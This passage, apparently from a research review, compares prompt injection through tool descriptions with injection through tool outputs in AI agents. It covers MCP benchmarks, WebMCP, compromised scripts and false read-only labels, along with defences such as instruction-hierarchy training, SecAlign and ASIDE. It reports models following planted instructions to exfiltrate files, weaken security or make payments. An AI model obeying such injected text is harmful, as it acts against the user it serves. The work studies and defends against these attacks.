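| Changes how the agent uses the honest tool | 80% | 70% | – | – |
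| States that the honest tool is out of date and directs the agent to another | 100% | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Claims to be the best tool | 70% | 90% | 80% | 50% |

On average, praise alone worked in 72.5% of runs, while the false statement that a tool was out of date worked in 87.5%. The gap is suggestive, but ten runs is a very small sample. A result of 80% from ten runs is compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 97%.

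The same study also tested instructions in outputs, which succeeded in 80% of runs when placed in web pages and 90% when placed in a tool's return value. Guo and colleagues conclude that agents rely heavily on descriptions. Their results support this conclusion but give no reason to think that descriptions are more dangerous than outputs.

A false claim can also be a single setting. MCP and similar systems let a supplier mark a tool as read-only, meaning it does not change anything. Lee and colleagues added a malicious tool with neutral metadata, and none of their three models used it. When they changed only the read-only setting, the average attack success rate rose to 87%, with 60% for GPT-5.4 and 100% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The exact rates may not be reliable, because the results for poisoned descriptions alone differed widely within the study. Those descriptions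 succeeded 93% of the time in this part of the study but 59% in the main experiment, and the rates for Claude were 100% and 38%. Even so, the jump from zero suggests that a false setting can mislead a model without any planted instruction.

Such a claim may also affect the client. A client might automatically approve a tool labelled read-only if it comes from a trusted server, but ask the user to confirm a destructive one (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If that server later became malicious, a false label could both make the model more likely to choose a destructive tool and let the tool run without the user's confirmation.

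### Getting a tool in front of the agent

The main counterargument is that poisoned descriptions are harder to deliver. Anyone can send an email or publish a web page that an agent may read. To poison a description, an attacker normally has to publish a tool and persuade someone to install it, or compromise a tool that people already use. On this view, an organisation that gets its tools from a few trusted suppliers has dealt with most of the problem of poisoned descriptions, but its agents must still read messages from strangers.

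Beurer-Kellner anticipated the objection that nobody would install an obviously malicious tool. A developer could publish a useful tool, wait for people to adopt it, and then make its description malicious. This makes the attack more plausible, but it also takes a lot of work, because the attacker has to build a tool people want or take over one they already have.

A malicious supplier could also put harmful code in the tool itself, but Ye and colleagues found that attackers rarely do this in practice, and suggest that modern malware detection is the reason. Descriptions get less scrutiny. A poisoned description can also influence what the agent does with the user's files, email and bank account, whereas harmful code on a remote server handles only what the agent sends it.

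Huang and colleagues cite a study that identified tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 open-source MCP servers. That would be a high rate if every case were a real attack, but some may not be, because honest descriptions can closely resemble poisoned ones. The figure also does not measure how many people use those servers. For an agent with a small, stable set of tools, outputs seem to be the more exposed channel.

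### When a website supplies the tools

The reply depends on somebody choosing which tools to install. WebMCP, a proposed web standard, largely removes that step. It lets a website offer tools to AI agents in the browser, so an agent can, for example, call a shop's checkout tool instead of working out which buttons to press. An early draft of the specification, the Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP*, compares a page that does this to an MCP server whose tools run in the browser. Chrome for Developers (2026) offers WebMCP as an origin trial from version 149 of the browser, so websites can test it with real visitors while the design is still changing.

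With WebMCP, an agent discovers a site's tools by visiting the site. If the agent in the invoice example goes to a supplier's WebMCP site to check an address, the site provides both descriptions, which enter through D, and outputs, which enter through m. The user has approved neither. An attacker who can publish a web page and get an agent to visit it can use both channels, so poisoning a description takes no more access than poisoning an output.

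Some difference remains, because an honest site may display text from strangers. A customer who posts a review on a shop's website can plant text in the output of the shop's tools, but normally can't rewrite the tools' descriptions. Chrome for Developers' June 2026 guidance for agent developers distinguishes between "malicious manifests", in which a site's tool definitions contain hidden instructions, and "contaminated outputs", in which an otherwise trustworthy site returns instructions written by a third party. Victor Huang of Microsoft made a similar distinction in slides for the group developing WebMCP. In *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (2025), he noted that a hostile site can also plant instructions in its own outputs. The group's December minutes, published by the web's main standards body (W3C, 2025), list attacks through metadata and through outputs as separate types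 of prompt injection, along with a third type that uses the input to a site's tools.

Third-party code makes it harder to tell who controls a tool description. Websites often load scripts from advertising and analytics companies, and the browser gives those scripts the same standing as the site's own code. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *WebMCP-Phalanx* that any of these scripts can register tools. Chrome blocks tools by default in frames from another site, but not tools registered by scripts that the page loads directly. An agent could therefore read a description written by an advertising supplier, even on the site of an honest shop that the user trusts.

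In their earlier study, Lee and colleagues simulated a compromised script of this kind. When the script registered a malicious tool under the name of a legitimate one before the session began, all three models used it every time, but they completed only 17% of the users' tasks, so a user would probably notice something was wrong. When the script instead added a tool with a poisoned description, the attack succeeded in 59% of runs on average, and the agents completed 81% of the tasks.

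A compromised script can already read and alter the page without an AI agent. WebMCP also lets it influence an agent that may have access to far more information about the user than the page does. In the slides, Huang assumes that a browser agent can act under the user's identity, draw on their browsing history and payment details, and carry information from one site to another. In one example, a clothes shop's search tool has harmless parameters for size and price, but also asks for age, pregnancy and location. A helpful agent might fill them all in. The shop would then learn private facts about an anonymous visitor without planting an instruction anywhere.

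Chrome for Developers' 2026 guidance on tool security mainly addresses honest websites. It asks sites to label tools that return content from users or outside sources, so that agents can treat the output with more suspicion. It also recommends keeping descriptions under 500 characters, whereas MCP sets no limit. These measures can help an honest shop protect its customers from a malicious reviewer, but they offer little protection from a malicious shop because it writes its own labels.

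The advice to agent developers has a similar weakness. Chrome for Developers tells them to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or annotations clearly state otherwise. A hostile site could mark its tool as read-only, the same false claim that misled the models in Lee and colleagues' experiment. The guidance also recommends scanning both descriptions and outputs for injected instructions, and allowing the agent to interact only with sites relevant to the user's task. Neither of these measures depends on the site describing its tools accurately.

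## What changes when an instruction moves from output to description

The best-controlled studies, from 2026, found that moving an instruction from a tool's output to its description often greatly changes how likely a model is to follow it. Some models are far more likely to follow the instruction in the description, and others in the output, so a shared flaw can't be the only factor.

Two benchmarks from 2025 had already found large differences between the channels, but their results are harder to interpret because both benchmarks changed the wording of the attack as well as its location.

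### Borrowing attacks from an output benchmark

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao et al., 2025) is the first large benchmark for tool poisoning. It contains 1,348 test cases, written with the help of language models and based on 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers. Each case combines an ordinary user request with an extra tool whose description is poisoned. The attack succeeds only if the agent uses one of the server's legitimate tools to do what the attacker wants, such as reading a private key or sending an email to the wrong person. If the agent calls the poisoned tool itself, the attack counts as a failure, which is lenient on the agent.

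Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded in 36.5% of cases on average, with rates ranging from 5.1% for Qwen3-14B with reasoning off to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in fewer than 3% of cases. The four Qwen3 models can reason before answering, and turning this on raised the success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points. Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they are better at following instructions.

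MCPTox compared the two channels by moving planted text from InjecAgent, an older benchmark for injection through tool outputs, into tool descriptions. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B followed the descriptions written for MCPTox in 41.8% of cases and the InjecAgent text in 0.1%. With reasoning off, the rates were 14% and 0.0%.

They hypothesize that the borrowed text became less prominent. A tool's output stands out because it is the newest text in the context when the model chooses its next action. A description is one of many standing entries in a list of tools, and the model may largely ignore an instruction there.

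The result shows that a test built for outputs can badly underestimate the risk from descriptions. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of location. Wang and colleagues report no success rate for the borrowed text in its original place, as an output read by Qwen3-8B, so we can't tell how far the rate fell when the text moved. They also did not test their own attacks in outputs, and the two sets of attacks differed in their wording and in the actions they were meant to trigger.

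### Four channels in one benchmark

MCP Security Bench, the 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, tests both channels on the same models. Ten models faced its 2,000 attack cases while using real tools. Software then checked whether the attacker had achieved their aim, such as changing a file. The table gives success rates, in per cent, for attacks that placed an instruction in only one channel.

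| Model | Tool description | Output posing as the user | Output posing as an error | Retrieved content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.85 | 0.33 | 1.31 | 30.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.62 | 91.80 | 64.92 | 40.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66.89 | 46.89 | 65.90 | 40.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.36 | 65.57 | 85.25 | 75.00 |
| Average of ten models | 20.21 | 45.69 | 39.21 | 20.00 |

On average, tool outputs look more dangerous than descriptions, and seven of the ten models followed fake user messages in outputs more often than poisoned descriptions. The exceptions were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5 almost never obeyed an output that posed as the user but followed about half of the poisoned descriptions, while GPT-4o-mini did nearly the opposite.

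If GPT-5 simply distrusted tool outputs, its 30% rate on retrieved content should have been close to zero too. In those cases, a legitimate tool returned a document that an attacker had altered, so the instruction still reached the model as a tool output. However, the sample was probably small. All the rates for retrieved content are multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 cases per model, and six successes out of 20 would be compatible with a true rate from 12% to 54%.

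Wording could explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues kept the attacker's request the same but gave it a different pretext in a description, a fake user message, a fake error and a retrieved document. The agent also had legitimate tools for the task alongside the malicious one in the description attacks, but lacked them in the attacks through a malicious tool's own output. The benchmark therefore cannot show how much of the gap between GPT-5's 48.85% and 0.33% comes from the instruction's location.

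Zhang and colleagues also combined a poisoned tool description with a tool output made to look like a message from the user. The combination succeeded in 56.07% of cases on average, more than either attack alone, and they suggest that the two reinforce each other. But using only the more effective attack on each model would have given an average of 57.0%, so the figures can be explained just as well without reinforcement. A hostile server that controls both channels still gains from using both, mainly because it doesn't need to know in advance which attack works better on a given model.

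Both benchmarks tested models that are now well behind the frontier. Their lasting contribution is the pattern of large gaps in both directions, which later studies could check with better controls.

### The same text in both places

In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) removed the difference in wording. Working in AgentDojo, they gave the agent an attacker-controlled tool and added identical planted text to either the tool's output or its description. They kept the user's task, the attacker's goal, the tools and the check for success the same. They ran 6,830 attempts on 13 models. The table shows a selection of the results, with success rates in per cent averaged over AgentDojo's four suites.

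| Model | Text in the output | Same text in the description |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8 | 74.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0 | 29.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50.9 | 46.5 |
| GPT-4o | 53.3 | 27.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9 | 6.8 |
| Average of 13 models | 37.5 | 31.5 |

The averages are fairly close, but individual models differ widely. In the Slack task suite, GPT-4.1 went from 96% to 4% when the text moved into the description, while Gemini 3 Flash went from 20% to 98.1%. A buyer comparing the two on outputs alone would choose Gemini, but on descriptions alone would choose GPT-4.1. Of the 78 possible pairs of models, 35 changed order in this way.

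This is good evidence that tool outputs and tool descriptions are not interchangeable and that descriptions are not always the more dangerous of the two. An instruction's location clearly matters, but Sakib and colleagues found that success depended even more on the combination of model and attacker's goal.

The experiment has two weaknesses, both of which would tend to favour descriptions. First, it used a single template for the planted text, which concerned what the agent should do before using the tool. That instruction is more plausible in a description than in an output, which arrives after the tool has run. Second, the rates count every attempt, including any in which the agent never called the attacker's tool and so never saw the planted output. The strong results for outputs on GPT-4.1 and Llama are therefore more convincing, and the strong results for descriptions on Gemini and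 GPT-5.4 somewhat less so.

The channel through which a model is more vulnerable can also vary between tests. Qwen3-32B was more vulnerable through descriptions in two suites and through outputs in the other two. In a small replication outside AgentDojo, with 160 runs on four models, the weaker channel stayed the same for Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 but reversed for Llama 3.3 70B, which followed 25% of the instructions injected in outputs and 75% of those in descriptions.

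A second study, Syed and Yasaei's *Same Payload, Different Channel* (2026), reached a more one-sided conclusion. It tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download. Five were "agent-native", meaning their developers advertised tool use as a main aim of training, and five were general-purpose. Attacks through descriptions succeeded in 53.3% of runs on the agent-native models and 46.0% on the general-purpose ones, while attacks through outputs succeeded in only 6.7% and 16.7%, respectively. Syed and Yasaei conclude that models treat descriptions as instructions and outputs as data.

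The description attacks came from one set of 50 cases and the output attacks from another set of 24, with different wording and goals, so the study did not compare the same text in two places, as the researchers say it did. They did compare each attack with a copy of itself in the user's own message, with the same tools available. That comparison shows that the output attacks were weaker to begin with. The table gives success rates in per cent, calculated from the study's counts.

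| Cases and models | Text in the user's message | Same text in the tool channel | Share of successes that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description cases, agent-native | 60.4 | 53.3 | 88 |
| Description cases, general | 90.1 | 46.0 | 51 |
| Output cases, agent-native | 26.1 | 6.7 | 26 |
| Output cases, general | 43.3 | 16.7 | 38 |

After this adjustment, models still followed instructions in tool descriptions more readily than those in tool outputs. Agent-native models followed instructions in descriptions nearly as readily as those from the user, but gave much less weight to those in outputs. For general models, the gap between descriptions and outputs is much smaller than in the headline figures.

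The two studies' results for the same version of DeepSeek-V3 show how much the choice of text can matter. Sakib and colleagues used the same text in both channels and measured 50.9% through outputs and 46.5% through descriptions. Syed and Yasaei used different text in each channel and measured 1.4% and 53.3%. Both found the model vulnerable to poisoned descriptions, but their output results differ by almost 50 percentage points. The test environments also differed, but the most likely reason for the gap is that Sakib and colleagues' output attacks were much stronger.

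### The trust region effect

Tool outputs vary as a channel for injection. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind *MCPXKIT*, kept the planted text fixed and varied where it appeared in the agent's surroundings. They built three test environments, for coding, general tool use and office work, with 30 long user tasks and 24 attacker goals. The text could appear in 36 places, including source files, web pages, reviews, emails and Slack messages. An agent reads all of these through its tools, so they all count as tool outputs.

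An agent cannot follow an instruction it never sees, so Guo and colleagues counted only the runs in which the agent had read the planted text. In the coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the project's README and TODO files in under 5% of its runs, so a success rate over all runs would have made those files look safe.

On average, GPT-5.4 followed an instruction in a README or TODO file 2.6 times as often as the same instruction in a code or data file. The team calls this the trust region effect because agents behave as if they trust some parts of their surroundings more than others. The team did not look for anything like trust inside the models, so the name describes only behaviour.

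The other environments showed similar differences. GPT-5.4 spread a phishing notice in 23% of runs when the instruction was in a GitHub comment, 17% when it was in a Slack message and none when it was in a Jira ticket. GPT-4o followed instructions in web pages and reviews in 55–64% of runs, depending on the suite, but those in emails in only 19–36%. The pattern also varied by model. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more susceptible to instructions in shared documents and calendar entries than to those in web pages, which GPT-4o often followed.

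Overall susceptibility varied even more. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 followed the planted text in at most 2.6% of runs in any environment, while Gemini 3.1 Pro followed it in 67.0% of coding runs and 65.3% of office runs. These figures are for one fixed text and may understate the risk from a better one. In 30 held-out tool-use cases, three standard attack texts never succeeded against GPT-5.4, but text from a model trained to write attacks with GPT-4o as its only target succeeded in 33.3%.

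When an attack failed, the agent had usually overlooked the injected instruction rather than recognised it as an attack. GPT-4o explicitly refused in 0.7% of the failed cases and GPT-5.4 in 33.2%. An agent that overlooks an instruction doesn't warn its user about the attack.

The 36 places do not include tool metadata, but an appendix adds two channels for comparison. The team put the same text at the end of the description of the agent's command-running tool and, separately, at the end of the user's request. They did this only for GPT-5.4 in the coding environment. The table gives success rates in per cent for six of the seven attacker goals.

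| Location of the text | List all files | Add a database flaw | Copy the system's account file | Write biased code | Add a dangerous shortcut | Delete the account file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 66 |
| Tool description | 100 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 67 |
| README | 86 | 79 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TODO | 61 | 59 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Code file | 19 | 11 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
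| Data file | 30 | 28 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

GPT-5.4 treated text in the description much like a request from its own user. The gap between descriptions and outputs was widest for the most harmful goals. The model added a dangerous shortcut to the computer's settings in every run when the instruction was in the description, and in at most 2% of runs when it was in a file. The comparison used the same wording throughout and excluded unread text, so it is the clearest evidence so far that a description can carry more authority than an output. The result also agrees with the 0.0% and 29.4% that Sakib and colleagues measured for the same model.

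The result still comes from one model in one environment, and the choice of tool probably made the effect larger. A coding agent uses its command-running tool for almost everything, so guidance in that tool's description is relevant at nearly every step. The description of an unrelated weather tool might have much less influence. Also, whoever supplies the command-running tool may already be able to run commands on the machine without prompt injection.

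A smaller test supports the same conclusion. *Nothing Breaks* (2026), a study of attacks that lead agents to accept weaker security, moved the planted text from a document into a tool's description, leaving the document harmless. The attack succeeded in 40 out of 40 runs on both models tested.

### Can lost prominence explain the results?

If the hypothesis from MCPTox is correct, the same text should work better in an output than in a description, and text the agent read more recently should work better than text it read earlier.

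The first prediction holds for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B in the main experiment by Sakib and colleagues. It fails badly for Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4, so it is not a general rule about language models.

The evidence on the second prediction is mixed. Guo and colleagues found that planted text worked better at the end of a document or message than at the start (51.2% versus 39.5% for GPT-4o in the tool-use environment), which is consistent with a recency effect. But they also had GPT-5.4 read four sources in all 24 possible orders for one office task, over 1,440 runs. The success rate was 6.8% when the agent read the planted text first and 4.9% when it read it last, a difference well within the margin of error. Recency seems to matter within a single document, but there is little sign that it matters across a whole task.

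Wang and colleagues also suggested that the borrowed text failed because it lacked an element that descriptions need. Sakib and colleagues removed the corresponding element from their own text and tested it on some of the models that were vulnerable to attacks in descriptions. The attack still worked, and a version reduced to the bare instruction succeeded in 21.7% of cases. The near-zero rates in MCPTox may therefore reflect Qwen3-8B, or the particular InjecAgent text, more than descriptions in general.

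Even for purpose-written attacks, the MCPTox rates may not carry over to other test set-ups. Syed and Yasaei reran 379 of the MCPTox cases with their own software. DeepSeek-V3 followed 10.6% of them, compared with 56.5% in the original study, though the two studies may have used different versions of the model. Syed and Yasaei's own description attacks, set among 16 plainly named tools, succeeded far more often than the MCPTox cases did in the rerun. This result fits the hypothesis, since a shorter list of tools would make each description more prominent, but the attacker's goals and the tool names also changed.

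A better explanation may be that outputs gain influence from being recent, while descriptions gain it from looking like part of the developer's set-up. Ye and colleagues' finding that text looks less like a system prompt the later it appears would support this account of descriptions. So would a control experiment by Syed and Yasaei. They showed models the same poisoned descriptions but marked the tools as unavailable, and the attack success rate fell from 53.3% to 25.5% on agent-native models and from 46.1% to 26.3% on general ones. Part of a description's influence therefore seems to come from belonging to a tool that the agent could use, and not only from its position. That influence does not amount to full authority, however, because when Syed and Yasaei moved all their attacks into the system message, the success rate rose from about 41% to 49.7% for agent-native models and 56.5% for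 general ones.

Which influence is stronger would then depend on how each developer trained its model. OpenAI's models fit this account. In the experiment by Sakib and colleagues, injections through outputs succeeded 53.3% of the time against GPT-4o and 54.9% against GPT-4.1, but never against GPT-5.4, which still followed 29.4% of the poisoned descriptions. One possible cause is training models to rank their sources, if that training made them less likely to follow instructions in outputs but not those in descriptions. Recency alone doesn't explain the pattern, because Qwen3.5-Flash was still more vulnerable through outputs on average.

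### What a matched experiment would hold fixed

To run this test on the invoice agent, researchers would put the same instruction, to make an extra payment, either in the weather tool's description or in the forecast the tool returns. They would keep the model, the user's request, the other tools and the check for an extra payment the same. The request would also have to require a forecast. Otherwise the agent might never call the weather tool, and the output attack would fail without testing whether the model resists it.

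The client and the framework must also stay the same, because they determine what reaches the model and how. MCP lets a server supply a general "instructions" field as well as its tool descriptions. In *Nothing Breaks*, an attack through that field failed in all 40 runs with OpenAI's Agents SDK, which does not pass the field to the model. When the researchers changed the software to pass it on, the attack succeeded in all 40. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that agents with the same model and identical updated tool definitions carried out the extra operations those definitions called for in 297 of 300 tasks in Claude Code and in none of 300 in OpenCode. Yet Shaikh and Montaruli found that earlier studies had not run one model through several frameworks to find out where resistance comes from.

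Testing the same wording in both places is not enough, because some text is more natural in a description and some in an output. A better design would take a range of texts, including some written for each channel, and test each one in both. None of these studies did this, though Sakib and colleagues name it as the main extension their work needs. It would show whether GPT-4.1 discounts descriptions in general or only discounted that one template.

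Timing is the hardest variable to control, because a model has the tool description from its first decision but receives a tool output partway through. Syed and Yasaei treat a similar difference, between a description and a user's message, as part of what they are measuring rather than a flaw to remove. That is reasonable for estimating real risk, since a real attacker would have the same advantage. It is a problem only for explaining why a model obeys the instruction, because position, timing and repetition all change together.

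An organisation choosing a model needs to know whether tool outputs or tool descriptions are the more vulnerable channel for that model and its own tasks. A short test can give a fair indication. Sakib and colleagues simulated an evaluator who tries five pairs of tasks through both channels and then tests only the channel that did worse. This recovered about 73% of the risk that testing outputs alone would have missed. Choosing the channel from existing results for the same family of models, with no new tests, recovered about 46%. When the evaluator had results only from other families, the outcome was worse than testing outputs alone.

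## Training models to rank their sources

Models differ widely in which channel they follow instructions from. Training is a likely reason, so developers may be able to remove this weakness through training. The usual method is to teach the model an instruction hierarchy, which ranks whose instructions prevail when they conflict. The system message normally comes first, then the developer, the user and finally tool outputs.

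The main argument for putting the separation inside the model is that the model has to interpret the text anyway, whereas a filter in front of it cannot reliably identify which parts matter. Controls outside the model can also make an agent less useful, as CaMeL's low utility in Amazon's benchmark showed. A well-trained model would also resist prompt injection in every application that uses it, including those whose developers have never heard of the attack. However, Pant and colleagues' theorem implies that training cannot guarantee this resistance.

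### Instruction-hierarchy training

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed this training in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They gave system messages the highest privilege, followed by user messages, the model's own outputs and tool outputs. They built two kinds of training example.

In the first kind of training example, the instructions at different levels were compatible. Wallace and colleagues split a request with several parts, such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, across the levels, and the model learned to respond as if it had received the whole request at once. In the second kind, the instructions conflicted, and the model learned to respond as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one. For simplicity, the researchers treated every instruction in web pages and tool outputs as conflicting. They planted instructions in the outputs and trained the model to give the answer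 it would have given without them.

The training improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's robustness by up to 63% in the paper's tests, and helped against some types of attack that were not in the training data. The model also refused some harmless requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo is now far less capable than the leading models, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The assumption that a model should ignore instructions in tool outputs also suits current agents poorly, because a coding agent that ignored every instruction in a project's files would be of little use.

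OpenAI was still developing the method in 2026. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why models are hard to train this way. A model may fail a test because it cannot follow the instruction, not because it ranks its sources wrongly. Conflicts between instructions can be subtle, and a model can learn to refuse too much as a shortcut. To address these problems, the researchers combine a dataset for reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good responses, with a process that generates new attacks during training.

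This training raised GPT-5-Mini's average robustness on 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%, cutting the failure rate by almost two thirds. Unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, and the model became more helpful on general safety tests, which suggests that it had not simply learned to refuse. It also reached the ceiling of an internal test of prompt injection in agents, but that test used a fixed set of attacks, so it gives little indication of how the model would fare against an attacker who adapts.

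### StruQ and SecAlign

*StruQ* (2024), by Chen, Piet and colleagues, proposes a simpler scheme with only two kinds of text, prompt and data, which the application sends separately. A small program in front of the model puts a reserved marker before each part and deletes any copies of the markers from the data. This addresses one of Pant and colleagues' objections, that an attacker can type an ordinary marker.

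The model still has to learn what the markers mean. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned it on a mixture of ordinary examples and examples with an extra instruction in the data. The target was always the correct response to the real prompt. The training data therefore contained many examples of ignoring the extra instruction and none of following it.

*SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) added the mistake. Each training example has an input x with an injected instruction, a preferred response y⁺ that answers the real prompt, and a rejected response y⁻ that obeys the injection. Training minimises the loss

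L = −log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy from before training, σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets the strength of the effect. The loss falls when the model makes the preferred response more likely, or the rejected one less likely, than the frozen copy does. SecAlign thus rewards widening the gap in likelihood between the two responses, while StruQ rewards only making the correct one more likely.

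StruQ reduced the success rate of simple handwritten attacks to below 2%, but an attack that searched automatically for effective text still succeeded 58% of the time on one Llama model. SecAlign reduced the success rate of even the stronger attacks in its tests to below 10%. Later, Peng and colleagues' adaptive attacks almost always succeeded against a model trained to resist injection. Strong results against fixed attacks, which both methods achieved early on, are now weak evidence of security.

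Neither method was designed for agents with tools. StruQ's training examples pair one prompt with one piece of data, so they contain no tool descriptions. An agent developer using the two-part format would have to choose a part for the weather tool's description. If the description went in the prompt part, training would teach the model to obey all of it, including any planted instruction. If it went in the data part, training would teach the model to ignore the guidance it needs to use the tool properly.

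### Marking every token

Both methods indicate a text's source with a marker near the beginning. Ye and colleagues found that the text's style can outweigh this marker. Some researchers have therefore changed the network so that every token carries information about its source.

*Instructional Segment Embedding* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds a learned vector to each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. The vector depends on whether the token belongs to the system message, the user's message or the data. ASIDE, the architecture by Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, instead rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees. It takes the numbers in an embedding two at a time and changes each pair as follows:

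(x, y) → (−y, x)

The rotated vector has the same length as the original but is at right angles to it. The word "pay" in an instruction therefore enters the network as a clearly different vector from "pay" in an invoice. The rotation is fixed, so it adds no parameters to the model, and an attacker cannot imitate it by typing anything.

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues then trained their models on ordinary instructions, without examples of attacks. The models separated instructions from data better than conventional ones and were more resistant on several prompt injection benchmarks. This is promising because the models had no particular attacks to memorise. But the models were fairly small, and the rotation does not stop data from influencing the output. Later layers have to combine instructions and data so that the agent can, for example, copy an account number from an invoice into a payment,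 and the network still has to learn which influences are legitimate.

With these architectures, the application's developer must still decide how to label a tool description. A designer could add a third representation for text from tool suppliers, but it would be hard to make training data that shows the model how far to follow such text.

### Developers' rules on authority

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), tool messages have no authority by default, and the model must treat any instructions in them as information. However, someone with authority can delegate it. For example, a user who asks a coding agent to add a feature implicitly wants it to follow the project's README file and its AGENTS file, which contains guidance written for AI agents.

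The model has to judge how far the delegation goes. OpenAI tells it to ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk, and ask about those that might be intended but could have serious side effects. In one example, a user tells the agent to follow new security procedures on a company wiki, but an attacker has added a step to the page that turns off two-factor authentication. The agent should ask the user before making any of the changes.

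The trust region effect may be partly intended in GPT-5.4. The model follows planted text more readily in README files, and under these rules OpenAI expects its models to take guidance from a README. An attacker who can edit the file benefits from the same expectation.

The 2025 rules treat tool descriptions differently. A system or developer message lists the available tools and their documentation, and plain text in such a message normally has the message's authority, which is higher than the user's. Read literally, this would let instructions in the weather service's description override those of the user who wants to pay the invoice. But another rule denies authority to quoted text and to anything in JSON, a common data format, wherever it appears. A description's authority could therefore depend on how the software formats it, even though formatting doesn't reliably show who wrote it.

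OpenAI also recommends that developers give the model enough information about each tool to judge whether to trust it. This is sensible if the developer writes the information, but if the client copies it from an MCP server, the model would be judging the tool by its supplier's own claims.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and organised the new version around five values, including faithfulness to human intent (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". Manipulation by third parties is now one of three main risk categories, but the rule that models should control the side effects of their actions dropped from the highest level to one that users can override.

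The new version includes an example close to the invoice task, in which an agent pays invoices automatically but checks with the user first if the bank details have changed (KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026). This check would stop some forged invoices as well as some injections. However, the Spec describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models do not yet fully meet it.

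Anthropic's approach has a similar imbalance between tool results and tool definitions. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to treat instructions in tool results, documents and search results as information, not as commands it must obey. But according to Anthropic's tool-use documentation, the API builds a special system prompt from the tool definitions and the developer's own system prompt.

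The table compares where the two kinds of text go in each scheme.

| Scheme | Tool outputs | Tool descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues' hierarchy | Lowest privilege | In the system message, in the paper's example of an email agent |
| StruQ and SecAlign | Data part | No place of their own, so the application chooses prompt or data |
| ASIDE | Data embedding | No place of their own, so the application chooses the label |
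| OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec | No authority unless someone delegates it | Listed in a system or developer message |
| Anthropic | Information, not commands | In the system prompt |

### Learning to distrust only one channel

A model trained under these schemes could easily learn to distrust tool outputs while treating tool descriptions as privileged. In training, it would see many tool outputs with planted instructions and be rewarded for ignoring those instructions. It would also see many ordinary tasks with honest tool descriptions and be rewarded for choosing the right tool and filling in the parameters as the description directs. If the training never included a poisoned description, the model would have no reason to learn that a description can exceed its authority.

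Similarly, Song and colleagues argue that hierarchy training and related defences work against many injections in tool outputs but often work poorly against tool poisoning, because applications usually load tool descriptions as privileged, system-level context. They did not test this, but it fits GPT-5's split result in MCP Security Bench and Sakib and colleagues' finding that GPT-5.4 followed planted text only when it was in descriptions. OpenAI has not published the training data for these models, so the explanation remains an inference.

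A second difficulty is that a hierarchy settles conflicts, and a poisoned description need not conflict with anything. Suppose the weather tool's description adds a step to take before any payment. The user asked the agent to pay an invoice and did not mention other steps, so the agent can follow both instructions. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* recognises that models must also handle instructions that leave details open, especially when they work as agents. Even if the model ranks its sources correctly, to reject the extra step it has to infer that the user would not want it, or that a weather service should not be giving directions about payments.

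Developers could include poisoned tool descriptions in the training data. The preferred response would use a description's guidance about its own tool and disregard any instructions about other tools. This is harder than training on outputs, as the identity-check service from the earlier section shows. Its description legitimately mentions payments, so the training examples would need some trustworthy signal of which tools may direct the use of which others.

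### Mock tool calls

If models reliably gave tool outputs the least authority, developers could guard against other untrusted text by presenting it as a tool output. Gros and Gleave (2026) tested this idea in May in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*. They studied models acting as judges, for instance deciding whether a submitted answer to a maths problem is correct. Developers usually paste the submission straight into the prompt, even though the person who submitted it may want to manipulate the verdict. Gros and Gleave instead made it look like the result of a tool call, expecting this to make the judge harder to manipulate.

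The researchers tested seven models on three tasks: marking maths answers, rating answers from 1 to 10, and choosing the better of two answers. For each model and task, they compared several ways of arranging the prompt. Three other models searched for effective attacks against each arrangement, with six searches each, so that all the arrangements were attacked about equally hard. They then tried the best attack from each search on 60 new items.

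Wrapping the text raised the attack success rate in 29 of 60 comparisons and lowered it in one. The other 30 showed no clear difference. The effect was strongest for marking maths, where the attacker's submission contained no solution. The table gives average success rates for that task, in per cent. In the columns marked "warning", the judge's prompt also included an instruction not to trust the submission.

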